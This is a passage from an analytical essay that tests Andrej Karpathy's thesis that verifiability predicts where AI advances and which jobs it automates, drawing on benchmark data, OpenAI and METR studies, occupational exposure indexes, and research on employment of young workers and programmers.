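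Nguyen may be right that mathematicians will adapt, but his reply also leaves the interpreting to people. The declaration is therefore consistent with Karpathy's thesis. It describes how AI has become extremely good at the part of mathematics that a computer can check, but the signatories believe the profession's main purpose is something else. A forecaster who assumed that mathematicians only prove theorems would overestimate how much of their job AI has automated.

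### Uneven results within AI research

If verifiability explained most of AI's unevenness, it should also help explain differences within technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, allows a rough test. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

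Agents were three times as successful at monitoring as they were with serving code, which is the opposite of what the simplest reading of the thesis predicts. Engineers can test whether serving code gives the right outputs and can time it to the millisecond. Monitoring often takes judgement, because a sudden change in a training run may be harmless or the start of a serious fault.

Agents may have done better at monitoring because an agent that watches a healthy run succeeds by reporting that nothing is wrong, whereas new serving code has to work with a large existing system and specialised hardware. The serving tasks may also have been longer. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That difference is much smaller than the one between monitoring and serving code, so the serving tasks would have to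 be much longer for length to explain the larger gap.

A defender of the thesis could reply that serving code is less verifiable than it looks. A realistic test may occupy many expensive chips, which makes practice inefficient, and engineers reviewing production code care about more than whether it runs. Both points are reasonable, but they explain the result after the fact. Someone ranking the two tasks by verifiability beforehand would probably have put serving code higher. Even when a good check makes it possible to recognise a solution, the solution can be hard to find. OpenAI's engineers describe a similar pattern in their work on ChatGPT's speed, which is easy to measure. Agents trace the cause of a slowdown, but OpenAI calls fixing it "the hard part".

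The same report shows that these figures have risen quickly since March, when agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone. Comparing different types of task is also risky, because people tend to delegate the work they expect an agent to do well.

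### Benchmarks and work graded by experts

Most evidence about AI's progress comes from benchmarks, which Karpathy calls "almost by construction verifiable environments". As Wei noted, a test that is hard to score rarely catches on. If AI improved equally at 100 kinds of work, but researchers had benchmarks for 18 of the 20 that are easy to score and only 2 of the other 80, nine tenths of the visible progress would be in verifiable work.

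Karpathy also points out that lab teams build training environments that resemble a benchmark's tasks. This makes models better at those tasks than at the wider skill, so the score overstates their ability. Together these effects can make the thesis look true even if verifiability has little influence on what AI could learn.

Figures from inside companies suggest that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the gap arises because real work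 is much messier than a benchmark. The comparison is rough because companies choose tasks and define success differently from benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Human experts can grade work that a computer cannot grade. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

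The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

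Newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, but the contrast between these scores is still informative. One success rate was about 19 times the other, even though the tests appeared within weeks of each other and experts had to grade the work in both. Ease of scoring cannot explain most of that difference. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task, and many required video, audio or three-dimensional models. GDPval also gives the AI the files and instructions it needs at the start.

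Models' rapid gains on GDPval fit the thesis poorly, because its tasks can't be graded with an answer key. Rubric rewards and transfer from verifiable tasks could both have contributed, and developers may have trained models for GDPval itself. All three explanations are compatible with Karpathy's later view that people can make most work somewhat verifiable, but none would have led a forecaster in early 2025 to expect a gain of 23 percentage points in a few months.

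### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even in programming, an automatic check covers only part of what an employer wants. SWE-bench grades each repair by running the project's own tests. Reed writes that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they also have to work with the code afterwards.

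In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. After allowing for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

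Some of the rejected changes did not properly fix the fault or broke something else, which the tests had missed but better tests could catch. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to measure. The study probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they would be in practice, because they could not revise a rejected change, as a human programmer usually can. The agents were also older models, from 2024 and 2025.

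## Occupational studies: whether verifiability predicts which jobs are automated

Karpathy's forecast about jobs relies on an analogy with the 1980s, when, he claims, specifiability was the best predictor of what computers would automate. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tested a similar idea. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a person can do by following explicit rules, and complement people who solve unfamiliar problems or communicate. Using US data from 1960 to 1998, they found that industries that adopted computers faster shifted more of their labour from routine tasks to analytical ones.

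The study supports specifiability only indirectly. The three economists could not observe whether anyone could write a task down as rules, so they instead used government ratings of occupations, such as how much the work requires finger dexterity or keeping to set standards. They also classed truck driving as work that computers were unlikely to take over. This was reasonable while programmers had to write the rules by hand, but neural networks have since learned to drive. A predictor can stop working when the way people make programs changes, which is why Karpathy proposes a new one.

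Specifiability also identifies individual tasks, and a job usually contains many. Cash machines took over a very specifiable part of a bank teller's work. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan recalls in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that they also made it affordable for banks to open more branches, and that the number of tellers grew.

### An index of what reinforcement learning could teach

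Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, come closest to ranking occupations by Karpathy's criteria. They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge how feasible it would be to build an RL environment for each of 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work in 894 occupations. The model first decided whether each task needs a physical body. Those that do, 43.9% of the tasks scored, received zero because the index covers only environments that exist in software. The model scored every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

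| Dimension | A task scores high if | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can decide whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Simulation | A computer can reproduce the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The necessary information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | It takes few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
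| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do it without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Output | It produces something that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The index rescales the mean of the eight scores to run from 0 to 100:

index = (mean score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with a mean score of 7.3 therefore gets 6.3 ÷ 9 × 100 = 70. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners, score zero because all their tasks are physical.

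The index is most informative where it differs from older measures of exposure. The most cited of these, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering their quality. In the version called beta, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Power-plant operators score low on beta because little of their work involves text, but high on the new index because instruments show the results of their actions immediately and a computer can simulate the plant. Chief executives show the opposite pattern, because a language model can speed up much of their writing and analysis, but their decisions are hard to simulate and people disagree about what counts as success.

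The new index and beta have a correlation of 0.912 across all tasks, but only 0.379 across non-physical tasks. Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from both measures giving physical work low scores. Among non-physical tasks, those that a language model can speed up differ considerably from those that RL looks well suited to teach.

The averaging is questionable. A task that scored 1 on verification and 10 on the other seven dimensions would have an index of 87.5, although Karpathy's argument implies that models can't be trained this way on a task nobody can score. Such tasks are probably rare, because the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation. But this correlation also makes it hard to tell whether verification matters more than, say, ease of simulation.

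The index measures feasibility, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet validated it against actual automation. It is also not independent evidence for the thesis, because their instructions told the scoring model that RL works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes and settings that a computer can simulate. Two other language models produced almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.965 and 0.971, but all three models followed the same instructions and may share misconceptions about what jobs such as railroad conductor involve.

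### Karpathy's own map of jobs

Four months after his verifiability post, Karpathy used a different criterion to score occupations. His *US Job Market Visualizer* (March 2026) covers 342 occupations and 143 million jobs. A language model read a government description of each occupation and rated its exposure to AI from 0 to 10. The prompt treats a "fundamentally digital" work product as a key signal of exposure and assigns at least 7 to any job that a person could do entirely on a computer at home. It does not mention verification. Its examples of jobs that score 8 or 9 include both software developers and graphic designers, although a computer can test a program far more easily than a logo.

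Ma (2026), in *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis*, reports an average score of 4.9, weighted by employment. Occupations paying over $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, and those paying under $35,000 averaged 3.4. Some of the results came directly from the prompt, which gives roofers as an example of a job that should score 0 or 1, and roofers received 1.

In his notes, Karpathy calls the scores "rough LLM estimates, not rigorous predictions" and warns that a high score does not mean a job will disappear. Software developers score 9, for example, but demand for software could grow as each developer produces more. In a post on X, which Ma quotes, he said he had made the map in two hours on a Saturday and taken it down because people had "wildly misinterpreted" it.

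*Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?*, a critique from the Indian think tank CSEP, finds that the map is broadly consistent with published research and puts 34.3% of US employment at 7 or above. It objects that the scores leave out how demand responds to lower costs, how the rest of the economy adjusts, and how tasks differ within an occupation. Karpathy had already conceded the point about demand. The differences within occupations are a greater problem for applying his thesis to jobs. For example, a computer can check whether an accountant has reconciled a ledger correctly, but not whether the accountant was right to advise a client to sell a business.

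The map is consistent with the thesis. Digital tasks are easier to restart and to repeat efficiently, so the map roughly captures two of Karpathy's three conditions. It omits the third, reward, which distinguishes his thesis from the more common view that AI will affect office work first.

### Why a learnable task may not be worth automating

Even if RL can teach a task, somebody has to pay for the training. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, treat this as a fixed cost for each task. If training costs $1 million, that is $100 per worker for a task 10,000 people do, but $50,000 per worker for a task only 20 people do. Applying their model to computer vision, they estimate that scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people. By this reasoning, payroll clerks are a more attractive target than power-plant operators because there are far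 more of them. The estimate may be too high for language models, because one model can serve thousands of tasks, but developers may still have to build environments for particular tasks.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which each task needs its own data and produces more as people and machines do it. Data from one task can also help with another. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that Farboodi and colleagues regard verifiability and frequent reward signals as the main influences on how much useful training data a task generates. AI could therefore improve faster at verifiable tasks once it starts doing them. But even when the model leads to full automation, the last part is slow, because the share of tasks done by people declines as a power law. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it would halve between years 10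 and 20 and not halve again until year 40.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, focus more on costs that arise after training. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having people verify the results. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automation, but the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. They use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because competition tempts firms to use the results unchecked. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much work falls into this zone.

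### Two meanings of "verify"

Karpathy uses "verification" to mean an automatic check that scores a model's attempts during training, while Catalini and colleagues use it to mean a person's check of each result at the time of use. A laboratory can spread the cost of the automatic check over every later use of the model, but customers have to pay for human checking each time. A task can be easy to check in one of these ways and hard to check in the other, as in these examples.

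| | Quick for a person to check | Slow for a person to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good automatic score in training | A short function with tests | A large change to a bank's payment software |
| No good automatic score in training | An illustration for a newsletter | A five-year company strategy |

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and an AI gets it right 90% of the time. Someone checks every result and redoes the failures by hand. Redoing one task in ten adds an average of 6 minutes per task. If a check takes 5 minutes, the average human time falls to 11 minutes. If a check takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 minutes, and the same AI saves almost no time.

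A job can be easy to train AI for and still be hard to automate. Programming has excellent automatic checks, yet in METR's study maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Formal proof suits both training and automation, because the program that scores attempts in training can also check the finished proof.

Early AI adoption has tracked what people can check quickly more closely than what software can check automatically. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an account of work by Catalini and colleagues, Murray lists summarizing text, generating images and writing code as tasks where adoption has clustered because people can check the output quickly. Of these, only code has a good automatic verifier.

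### What has happened to employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month to compare employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

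The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

These data do not test verifiability directly. The study measures exposure by beta and by how people use Claude, and across all occupations beta is too close to the RL index to separate the two explanations by comparing occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating "checkable" tasks that used to justify entry-level jobs, but they do not measure how checkable the tasks are. Their 2026 summary of results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, emphasises codified knowledge,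 which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on it. A model could learn such knowledge by imitating text, without practising against a verifier.

The RL index cannot explain the age gap either. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give every position the score of its occupation, so a new programmer and one with 20 years' experience get the same score.

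Newer research on programmers provides stronger evidence that AI caused a change in hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied how 5,414 multinational firms adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Adopters were already hiring more than other firms before Copilot existed, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. But all the firms were GitHub customers that reviewed their contracts on schedules set before Copilot's launch in January 2023. A scheduled review made adoption easier, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

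Raymond and Dillon estimate that, a year after the review, Copilot had reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% at firms that adopted it because of the review. Technical headcount and departures did not change measurably. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces hiring does little to promote it.

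Within technical work, the decline was concentrated in junior jobs that were mostly coding. This fits the thesis, since code is much easier to check automatically than design or discussions with customers. But the amount of coding had no comparable effect on the hiring of experienced workers, so verifiability cannot be the only factor. Experienced engineers may be worth more when there is AI-written code to review, which would be an effect of human rather than automatic checking.

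The timing also complicates Karpathy's explanation. The study ends in June 2025, and Karpathy dates the rise of RLVR to that year. Copilot initially ran on Codex, an OpenAI model that had learned mostly by predicting code people had written. Much of the decline in hiring therefore probably came from tools trained with little practice against a verifier. The ease of testing code may still have contributed, because programmers could quickly discard bad suggestions.

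In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment in programming-intensive occupations kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ programmers did not account for the slower growth. Raymond and Dillon estimate that at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 came from forces that affected technical workers generally, both at firms that adopted AI and at firms that did not. Attributing the whole fall to AI would therefore overstate its effect.

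### Writers and illustrators

Some of the first people to lose work to generative AI did work that is hard to verify. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied a large online freelance marketplace in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT was released, freelancers in the occupations it affected most, such as writing, got fewer jobs and earned less. The release of image generators had similar effects on freelancers who did visual work. There is no correct answer to check a blog post or an illustration against, so Karpathy's criterion would have predicted that AI would automate this work much later.

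A defender of the thesis can reply that imitation was enough for this work. The internet contains many articles and pictures to learn from, and many clients wanted something competent and cheap, which a model can produce without surpassing its examples. Karpathy's original post lists imitation as one of two fallbacks for tasks that can't be verified. Clients could also judge an illustration at a glance, and a poor one did little harm.

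Peake (2026), in *AI Came for the Coders. Understanding Why Tells Us Who’s Next*, suggests how the thesis could cover such cases. He trained a model to copy his voice, and his wife could not tell the recording from him. He argues that a voice is easy to verify because a computer can compare the copy with the original. This works for copying a particular voice, but a client who orders a new illustration has no original to compare it with. Counting mere resemblance to human work as verification would bring back the looser 2017 version of the thesis.

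The imitation reply explains why the freelancers lost work, but it weakens verifiability as a predictor of which work is automated first. A forecaster in 2022 would have predicted better by asking whether examples were plentiful, whether buyers could check the result quickly, and how serious a mistake would be. The case is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that verifiability predicts where AI will go beyond competent imitation. Losing some freelance orders is also much less than automating a whole occupation.

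### Why capability alone does not put people out of work

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan accepts that AI is much better at verifiable tasks than at others and expects it to keep improving at them. He denies that this will suddenly put people out of work, whatever companies achieve in the laboratory. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. AI speeds up the coding, which he estimates was only about a third of the work. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, an engineer could produce at most 1.5 times as much.

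Automation also requires reliability. If an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks always succeeds at the same ones, a company can safely give it those. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Integration with existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation add further delays, and Narayanan expects these obstacles to take decades to overcome.

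Narayanan's most striking example is translation, one of the tasks where Karpathy in 2017 expected neural networks to succeed. Narayanan says that AI nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable. When translation gets cheaper, people want more of it. But demand will not always grow enough to offset the labour saved, even if it has grown in the past.

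Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the argument to technology companies and conclude that executives have blamed AI for layoffs with other causes. Raymond and Dillon's finding that departures did not rise supports these doubts about layoffs. But Raymond and Dillon also found that hiring of junior engineers fell sharply within a year, well before any AI could do the whole job. Companies can need fewer junior engineers as soon as AI does the part of the work they used to do.
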